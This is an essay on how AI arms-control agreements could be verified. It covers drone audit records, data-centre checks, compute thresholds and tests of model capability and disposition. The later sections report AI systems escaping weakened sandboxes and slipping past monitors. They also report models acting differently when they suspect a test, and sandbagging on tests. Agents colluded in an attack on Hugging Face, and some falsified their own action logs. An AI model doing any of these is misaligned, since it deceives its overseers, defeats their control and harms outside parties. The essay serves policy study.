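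The scheme would be cheap, because armies already routinely record their remote attacks. It would also protect most secrets, but an enemy who broke into the archive could learn from the time stamps how many attacks an army had ordered and when. Gubrud and Altmann therefore slightly overstate the protection when they say that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish".

### What a matching record leaves open

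A matching record can show what the operator saw and how long the operator took, but not whether the operator exercised judgement. Gubrud and Altmann try to address this with rules that require the commander to hold fire unless there is enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. The operator may also have to take one deliberate action to select the target and another to attack it. They would exempt defences against incoming missiles and shells when people react too slowly, provided the system waits for a human decision as long as it safely can.

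These rules would exclude the worst cases. The time stamps might expose some of them without anyone opening a record. If a console sent an attack order every two seconds for ten minutes, it would have sent 300, and no operator could have examined that many targets in that time. But an operator who waited twenty seconds each time and then approved whatever the computer suggested would look careful on video.

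The hash also protects a record only from the moment the glass box computes it. If an army feeds the box a staged video, the box will seal it. Altmann writes that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and that the whole scheme needs development and testing.

Unregistered weapons are a bigger gap. The treaty organisation can inspect only the drones it knows about, and a drone without a glass box leaves no code. If one destroys a bus, the inspectors will find nothing in their archive for that time, and the army can say the drone belonged to somebody else. That is hard to disprove when both sides fly the same models.

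The equipment also has to keep working during a war, when inspectors may be unable to reach the bases. New START inspections never resumed after the pandemic, even though the United States and Russia were not at war with each other. An army that has lost its records may say that the enemy bombed the control station, and this will sometimes be true. Suppose 5 per cent of records are lost innocently, or 250 in 5,000 attacks. If the army also carried out 50 autonomous attacks and destroyed the evidence, the total would rise to 300, or 6 per cent, and inspectors could hardly tell the difference.

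Gubrud believes the risk of exposure would be enough to deter states from using autonomous weapons. This is plausible for a government that expects to remain in the treaty and would be harmed by a scandal, but a government that fears it is about to lose a war will care less about a later inquiry. Altmann himself says that political will is the main problem, and that nobody knows whether states would hand over their records.

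### Clues from the battlefield

Investigators can collect some evidence without the help of the system's owner. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) describes the evidence that might settle such a dispute.

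On its own, the speed of an attack is weak evidence of whether a person approved it. A person needs a fraction of a second to react to a flash of light and much longer to recognise a tank and decide to attack it. If a drone fires a tenth of a second after a tank comes out of a barn, nobody approved the shot in that interval, but the operator may have approved the tank as a target before it went into the barn. Measuring the delay also requires a good sensor pointed at the right place, and an army could program its drones to wait a few seconds before firing.

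The number of drones is somewhat better evidence. When hundreds attack together, Kallenborn thinks it unlikely that people are controlling each one individually. However, drones that follow routes set before take-off can produce much the same effect, and few people want to ban those. The evidence is stronger if the drones change course together when something unexpected happens, because a preset route could not explain that.

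Altmann lists fast reactions and implausibly large swarms as reasons for inspectors to demand a record, though neither would prove a breach. Inspectors would use battlefield evidence to decide which attacks to ask about and the glass box to help judge the answers.

A recovered drone can reveal much more. Russia and Ukraine have built and used millions of drones and lost a great many of them. Investigators may find flight logs, images and video, and they can trace components to their makers. If they find code for choosing targets, they know the drone could have attacked on its own, but they need a flight log to know that it did. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators have fewer reference copies of them than of commercial models. The side that finds the wreck is often also the one making the accusation, so others may suspect it of tampering.

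Kallenborn considers it strong evidence that a drone acted autonomously if it had no way to receive commands in flight. A missing radio alone doesn't show this, because some drones receive commands through a fibre-optic cable. A cruise missile may also have no link at all and still hit a building that a person chose before launch. The lack of a link is therefore strong evidence of autonomy only if the drone was also chasing targets that nobody could have picked in advance.

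The other missing part is a chip designed for AI. Kallenborn takes its absence as strong evidence that a drone could not act autonomously, and its presence as only weak evidence that it could, since the same chip can help with steering or processing data. But he also mentions that hobbyists have built paintball guns that pick their own targets. A program that shoots at anything that moves can run on an ordinary processor. Without an AI chip, sophisticated target recognition is therefore unlikely, but a crude autonomous weapon is still possible.

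Many modern drones have both a command link and a chip that can run AI, so neither of Kallenborn's strongest clues helps with them.

### AI in a data centre

An AI model that drafts orders in a headquarters leaves traces of its behaviour only in computers that its owner controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of verification that could reveal what such computers are doing. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a state would have to defeat several to hide a breach. They apply to both the training and the use of models, but the table covers only use.

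| Layer | What it could show | What it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | Which model produced an output, and from what input | Chips that resist tampering by their owner | Early versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
| **Network taps** | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted; the best versions need redesigned hardware | Nobody has fully solved the analysis |
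| **Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs of sample work** | Whether declared work accounts for most of the computing | Sensors, stored data and a separate secure computer cluster | Technical problems remain, and the results would be imprecise |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Breaches that staff know about | Private contact with staff, protection and rewards | Ready to set up, but of uncertain value |
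| **Interviews with staff** | Contradictions and slips | Access to the right people | Simple, but some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | No cooperation from the other side | Already in use, but of uncertain value |

The technical layers could give more detail but need much more work. Security features in chips could provide the most direct evidence, since the chip itself would certify what it had run. But lone researchers with small budgets have broken such features before, and hardware flaws often cannot be repaired. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million leading Nvidia chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

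One way to check how an AI system acted is to re-run a sample of its work. The owner stores each prompt, the model's answer and the settings that produced it. Inspectors then re-run some of these cases on a secure machine. If they get the same answer, the declared model could have produced it. Rounding errors and deliberate randomness can change an answer, but Baker and colleagues think the owner can control both by recording or fixing the right settings. They estimate that storing the data would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model.

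A military owner would worry more about secrecy, because its prompts may contain classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could choose a small random sample from a list of hashes, so the owner would need to store only that sample. The secure machine could then report only whether the test had passed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check the data entering and leaving a whole data centre. Devices on every cable would compute hashes of the traffic. The operator would keep the data, and an auditor would keep the hashes. The auditor could later pick some hashes and demand the data behind them, which a separate secure facility would examine. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least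 one false record. Each side could watch the other's equipment through simple optical splitters, so they would not need a processor that both trusted.

They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but they have not yet tested the design in practice. The device would also need guards and inspections to make sure the data centre had no other outside connection. It is mainly meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving unnoticed, and would not by itself prevent secret work inside.

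Record-keeping does not always need new equipment. Citing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that AI developers keep meeting notes, code changes and computing logs, and give inspectors selected records on request. Inspectors could compare the records with something visible, such as the products a company releases. In a headquarters, they might compare the model's drafts with the commands that reached the drones, if the army let them see both.

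A headquarters would still be hard to check, because the six layers are mainly for systems that use thousands of chips for months. A model that drafts orders might need only a few servers. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might cover such small uses. Sensors probably could not, because a small system would fall within their margin of error. Staff are also less likely to reveal a small system, because a handful of people can run a finished model in secret, whereas the papers on three well-known AI models list between 287 and 1,254 contributors each.

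Ease of verification also depends on whether a rule requires something or forbids it. If a treaty required a headquarters to use a particular approved model, inspectors could check samples of that model's work. A treaty that forbids AI to issue commands is harder to verify, because inspectors would have to be confident that no computer they hadn't checked was issuing them. An undeclared server could escape inspection, just as an unregistered drone could.

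Even complete records of a model's output would not show whether an officer had read an order before sending it. Some commercial systems record part of this step. When a model uses another program, for example to send a message, the AI provider can add a digital signature that identifies the model and its request. In the operations room described earlier, such a signature would be evidence that the model itself had sent the order. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that two of four major AI providers already offer such signatures.

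Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI in use. The basic technology for fifteen of them is already on the market. However, Ansari rated seventeen of the twenty inadequate against a state that ran the AI on its own computers, and the other three, including signed requests, only partially protective. The readiness ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second person who rated seven of the methods agreed on five and differed by only one step on the other two. The conclusion about states is hard to dispute, because most of the methods depend on an honest company running the service, and an army would run the service itself.

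### Before the act or after it

Inspectors can check how a system is set up before it acts, or check what it did afterward. Arms control has mostly relied on checks made beforehand, such as counting the warheads on a missile before anyone fires it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification can use physical measurements that experts check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harm in advance.

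As with detargeted missiles, an advance check is reliable only for the time it would take the owner to change the system. Inspecting more often helps only up to a point. Baker and colleagues expect that checking ten times as often would cost roughly ten times as much, and even daily checks would be far too slow for a setting someone can change in minutes.

Another approach is to make the forbidden act physically difficult. Baker and colleagues describe tamper-proof chips that would block forbidden work. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a separate security processor that would control an AI chip and generate statements about its behaviour that others could verify. States might use such devices to prove to each other that their drones need a human decision before attacking.

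Both sides would have to trust the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in every thousand. If a factory had secretly weakened 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With only ten weakened devices, the chance would be about 1 per cent. The lock must also distinguish a person from a program, because software can send an approval code as easily as an operator can.

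| Method | Before or after the act | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Time to switch a compliant system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading the software** | Before | Hidden code and later updates | How the weapon works | Minutes |
| **Glass box** | After, usually by months | Poor judgement, staged records, unregistered weapons | Timing of all attacks, details of those under inquiry | Seconds |
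| **Drone forensics** | After | Drones that nobody recovers or can decode | Whatever is in the wreck | Seconds |
| **Chip certificates, taps, sensors and re-runs** | Mostly after, by days or months | Undeclared computers, many small systems, what people did with the output | Little if the secure equipment works; models and prompts if it fails | Minutes |
| **Whistleblowers, interviews and spies** | Either | Plans that few people know | Whatever people reveal | Minutes |
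| **Locked hardware** | Before, by blocking the act | Unlocked or tampered devices | Some details of chip design | As long as it takes to break the lock or get other hardware |

Only locked hardware slows a switch from following the rule to breaking it, and nobody has yet shown that a lock can withstand a determined state. The other methods leave the owner able to break the rule at once, so they mostly have to work through deterrence. Suppose an army gains 1 unit from each attack without human approval and loses 200 if inspectors expose one. If each attack has a 1 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss is 2 units, which exceeds the gain, so the army does better to comply. Deterrence works even when the evidence arrives late, as long as the government still fears the penalty.

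### A ban on automated nuclear launch

Suppose the United States and China turned their 2024 statement into a treaty that banned machines from launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. A glass box in each command post could record whether an officer had given the order. But a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, and an inquiry months later could not undo the damage.

The prospect of an inquiry would not deter much either. A government willing to risk nuclear retaliation will not change its mind because inspectors might criticise it afterwards. The greater danger is a launch in response to a false alarm. No government would choose that outcome, so a threat to punish it would come too late to influence the decision that mattered, which was to connect the warning system to the missiles.

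Checks on data centres would not help much either, because a launch system does not need advanced AI. A simple program on an ordinary computer could order a launch when its sensors detected nuclear explosions, and inspectors who accounted for every AI chip in the country would still miss it.

Inspectors would therefore have to gather the evidence before the act. Letting them read the launch software would expose some of a country's most closely guarded secrets, and a rival might learn how to block a retaliatory strike. Inspections that thorough would fail what Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement.

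The two sides could exchange hashes of their exercise records and later open a few of the records for inspection. The opened records would show that officers practised making the decision, but they would also show how long the officers took, which an attacker would like to know. They would not show how the system was set up for a real war.

A physical switch between the computer and the missiles would be better evidence than software, especially if inspectors could trace the wiring. But they would have to enter the launch centre to trace it, and a motor could turn the switch instead of a person. The owner could also add another connection after the inspectors left.

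An engineer who designs the system or an officer who operates it could reveal an automatic launch mode before anyone used it, and the rival would not need access to the command system. But a government cannot count on getting such a warning in time. The Western public heard about Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, only after the Cold War.

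## What can be measured about an AI model

Because it is hard to check how an AI system behaves, some proposals would follow older arms treaties and limit what systems can do. SALT II limited the number of launchers, whatever Soviet leaders meant to do with them. An AI treaty could likewise limit how capable AI models can be, regardless of their owners' plans, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would in the United States.

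The argument for a ceiling depends on outsiders being able to measure capability, the measure meaning the same thing from year to year, and a model below the ceiling being unable to do what the treaty is meant to prevent. Even missile silos did not fully meet these conditions, because both sides added warheads during the SALT I freeze and the same number of silos became more dangerous.

The parties to an AI treaty could measure how much computing went into a model, how it scores on tests of what it can do, or how it behaves when it has a choice.

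### Large training runs are hard to hide

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations (1 followed by 25 zeros), and a short-lived American export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, set its threshold at 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

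An AI chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 7,900 years to do 10^26 operations. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 such chips, which draw tens of megawatts of power and need special cooling and networks. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" and points out that it leaves evidence before the model is finished. Under a treaty, a training run could therefore give some warning, as the digging of a missile silo did.

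*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors might check that nobody is carrying out a forbidden training run. They would start by finding the chips. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow them from the factory to the data centre, count them there and install cameras. Future chips might report their own location, which others could check by timing the chips' replies to servers in known places. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because a cheat could spread one training run over many small sites.

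Each data centre would then have to show that its chips had been busy with other work. On the same assumptions, 10,000 chips can do about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, so one centre of that size could not reach 10^26 in that time, but three together just could. Inspectors would compare each centre's records with samples of its work and add up the operations they could not account for.

A simpler method is to restrict the cables that connect the chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions send out mostly text. Inspectors could, for example, let chips communicate quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly with anything outside their group. The groups could still serve users but could not train a large model together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing equipment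 and no access to the owner's code.

Measurement would have to cover far more than the famous laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in 2026 that the leading developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power.

### The same result from less computing

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one scale to compare models that never took the same test. Using that scale, it estimates that the number of operations needed for a given result falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would take 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later.

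Older estimates of the rate were lower. Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. The table applies both rates to a run of 10^26 operations, with chip speed held at today's level.

| Years later | Operations, if efficiency grows sixfold a year | Chips for a 100-day run | Operations, if efficiency doubles every 16 months | Chips for a 100-day run |
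|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| **1** | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 17,200 |
| **2** | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10,200 |
| **3** | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,100 |

The difference matters a great deal to inspectors. Suppose they can account for 90 per cent of the work in the centre with 10,000 chips. The other 10 per cent is about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, far too few to produce a dangerous result that takes 10^26. Two years later, at the faster rate, the same number of operations would be enough.

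The sixfold rate may overstate what a cheat could do with a small hidden cluster. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In its invented example, one technique makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A cheat who made a run smaller to hide it would lose part of the gain.

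But powerful models already fall below the 10^26 line. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that outsiders had usually guessed too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the news really bad for agreements that depend on checking compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since Kaplan's disclosure covered only "most" of them.

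Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that the company had been recommending a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models took under 10^26 FLOPs to train"). If efficiency grows sixfold a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about 15 months of efficiency gains.

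Lowering the threshold would also give regulators more models to oversee, and the number above any fixed threshold already grows each year as chips get cheaper and developers spend more. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI separately concluded that regulators would have to raise their thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models. But a higher threshold would exempt models that are more capable.

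*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a compute threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely, and updating it as the technology changes. A national regulator can update the threshold easily, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on each change, and a country whose researchers had just found a way to train models with much less compute would have reason to delay.

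### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

A lower threshold also requires closer monitoring, since 800 chips are much easier to hide than 29,000. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that better monitoring can narrow the range of agreements two rivals would both accept.

Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. Both sides could keep training, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. Both might want this if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign.

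The records that reveal an undeclared run, such as chip counts, network traffic and patterns of use, might also show a monitor how quickly a country could mobilise its computing in an emergency, or which sites do secret work. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security. Daley adds that AI will improve the monitor's analysis, so the same records will reveal more.

Suppose a monitor needs records from 40 of a country's 100 large data centres to be confident of noticing an undeclared run, and the country can hand over records from up to 60 without revealing its secrets. Any number from 40 to 60 is acceptable to both. Better software then reduces the number the monitor needs to 30, but also lets it work out the country's secrets from 25. No number is now acceptable to both, because the monitor needs at least 30 and the country can safely share only fewer than 25.

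Better software would not always narrow the acceptable range. If the safe number had fallen only from 60 to 55, the range would have grown from 20 data centres to 25. Daley's argument shows that stronger monitoring can narrow the room for agreement, but real figures are needed to establish whether it will. An inspected country must also consider that its rival can keep the records and analyse them again in ten years with better tools.

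Daley expects politics to make the problem worse. A country that fears spying will restrict access to its records, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more access. In the early 1960s, instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, so enforcing a ban on all nuclear tests required inspections. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

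Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring equipment that can report whether a country is complying and little else, and to let the inspected country check what the equipment collected. Daley admits nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. The equipment would also have to detect forbidden training runs quickly, because finding one after someone has copied the finished model gives no warning.

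### Measuring the model instead

A treaty could avoid the drift in efficiency by measuring the finished model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, recounts. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts:

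*loss on one word = −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)*

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right word a probability of one half, 1.39 if it gave it one quarter, and zero if it gave it a probability of one. Developers average the loss over a large body of text, and a lower average means a better model. A model counts as having reached a given loss even if it did so with a sixth of the computing.

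However, models also improve after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to have them practise tasks and reward them for success. Kaplan notes that loss does not reflect this stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives his figures for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their losses were almost identical, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. A limit on how low loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

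Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates this gap using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap on loss could at best cut the speed of progress by about half.

Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every word with a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and it satisfies any cap. An auditor would notice this trick, but there may be subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a cap, with auditors who read the training code and data. They also warn that companies would keep finding more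 efficient methods under the cap and could use them all at once if it ended, which would make breakout faster.

### Good scores and poor scores

Capability tests give a model tasks and record how well it does them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down intermediate steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned mental arithmetic and can dodge monitoring too?").

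A good score is strong evidence that a model has a capability, because the model has already done the task. The main exception is a model that saw the answers in training. A poor score is weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability, because it can have many other causes. For example, the testers may have given poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or the owner may have trained the model to do badly.

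Suppose inspectors think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can plan a serious cyber attack. If it can, their test brings this out 60 per cent of the time, and if it can't, it passes by luck 1 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the estimate from 50 to 98 per cent:

*0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.98*

If the model fails the test, the estimated probability that it has the ability falls only to 29 per cent. If the owner has trained the model to hide the ability, so that the test finds it only 20 per cent of the time, a fail lowers the estimate only to 45 per cent.

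If a treaty capped capability, inspectors would mostly be looking for low scores, which are weaker evidence than high ones, and the owner would want the model to do badly. SALT II's counting rule avoided this problem because it relied on missile tests that the other side could watch. But the owner of an AI model can test its full ability in private and show inspectors something less.

Inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and checking that the model there is identical to the one in use. They doubt that current chips are secure enough to keep out a state.

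Ho and colleagues observe that models reach the top marks on most capability tests within years or even months, after which the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to test.

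### Acts that need little capability

Even perfect measurements of capability would help only if the forbidden act took more capability than the permitted ones. That may be true of a ban on superintelligence, but not of a rule that a person must approve each strike, because a drone needs the same ability to recognise a tank whether or not it waits for an operator. A capability limit low enough to rule out target recognition would probably also rule out the software that sorts photographs on a phone. An automatic nuclear launch system could run on an ordinary computer.

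A ceiling on training compute would also not cover abilities that a model gains after training. Daley notes that a model can do new things if its owner lets it use more computing power on each answer, without a new training run that others could detect.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing that companies use to make AI more capable, while leaving them free to use it for safety research. They prefer to count a doubtful activity as forbidden, much as SALT II counted doubtful silos as holding several warheads. Computing can be measured, but the same chips can do either kind of work, so inspectors would have to find out what the work was for. The proposal would therefore limit purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but without a physical substance for inspectors to weigh.

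### Testing what a model tends to do

A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could do several things. Testing dispositions is the nearest thing in AI to reading a rival's intentions, and in some ways it is easier. Researchers can put a model through the same crisis a thousand times and change one fact each time, which nobody could do with Brezhnev. They can also read the reasoning the model writes as it works.

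In November 2026 Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, to test whether its models would still respect the limits. Claude Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, a model about five months older, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

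AISI's experiments were closer to a test of capability. Researchers had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs. In the most weakly defended sandbox, 45 per cent of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without the usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The two sets of tests differ too much to combine, but they suggest that a model can become less inclined to break out of a sandbox while getting better at it.

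It is hard to know how far such results apply outside the laboratory. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of an early version of Mythos 5.2 for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model considered that it might be in such a test in 96 per cent of cases. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

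Suppose the 96 per cent figure also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test, which it may not. In 1,000 scenarios, the model would suspect a test in 960 and break the rules in 31. If all 31 breaches came from the other 40 scenarios, the model's breach rate when it did not suspect a test would be 78 per cent. If none did, that rate might be close to zero. The overall rate of 3.1 per cent is consistent with either case.

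Testers could look separately at the 40 runs in which the model suspected nothing, but 40 is a small sample. Even if the model broke no rule in any of them, its true rate of rule-breaking could be 7 per cent, since a model with that rate would get through 40 runs without a breach about one time in 18. If the model suspects nothing in only 4 per cent of runs, testers would need 25,000 scenarios to get 1,000 such runs, and those runs may be unusual in other ways.

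A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. If it has the same suspicion in real use, the test still resembles real use. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may do things to real people that it would not do if it knew they were real.

The result also depends heavily on the scenario. After its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic simulated one of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took such action only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about inferring how they would behave in the real world.

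Dispositions also change quickly, which is a problem for a treaty. The improvement from 39 to 3.1 per cent shows how much one version of a model can differ from the next. A rival that had tested Mythos 5 in June would have learned little about the model that replaced it. As with capability, a government could also show inspectors a well-behaved version and use another.

### The intrusions of 2026

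In July 2026 OpenAI ran a security test with thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

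Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its own models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. Another kept saying that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence to the contrary. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident at the institute in which agents acted against real people beyond the limits of their task.

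None of the operators in these cases wanted a real break-in, but their models broke rules that the operators meant to keep. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that developers cannot yet guarantee that such systems will always behave as intended. A government could therefore sign an agreement on human control in good faith, give the right orders and still have its system break the agreement.

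Testing beforehand did not prevent this. Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal that its models would behave so badly. The OpenAI agents achieved things together that none could have done alone, so testing one model at a time would have underestimated them. Training compute did not identify the danger either. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 operations alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

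These cases are weaker evidence about everyday use. The models had instructions to attack something, ran without the safeguards that customers get, and in Anthropic's cases never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyber attack. But a military system would be much more like the models in these tests than like an office assistant, because it would be used to carry out attacks.

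The owners also took a long time to learn what had happened, although they had full records and good reason to look. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. A fourth, from January, was not found until August because the first search had missed a set of records. Even complete records may be unreliable if the system can alter them. In about 7 per cent of the cases they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

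Suppose a military headquarters forbids its AI model from sending orders to drones, but the model finds a way to send an order anyway. The drone destroys a convoy, and the government truthfully says that no person ordered the attack. Its rival sees the same burnt trucks it would see after a deliberate breach, and the government itself may need months to find out what happened.
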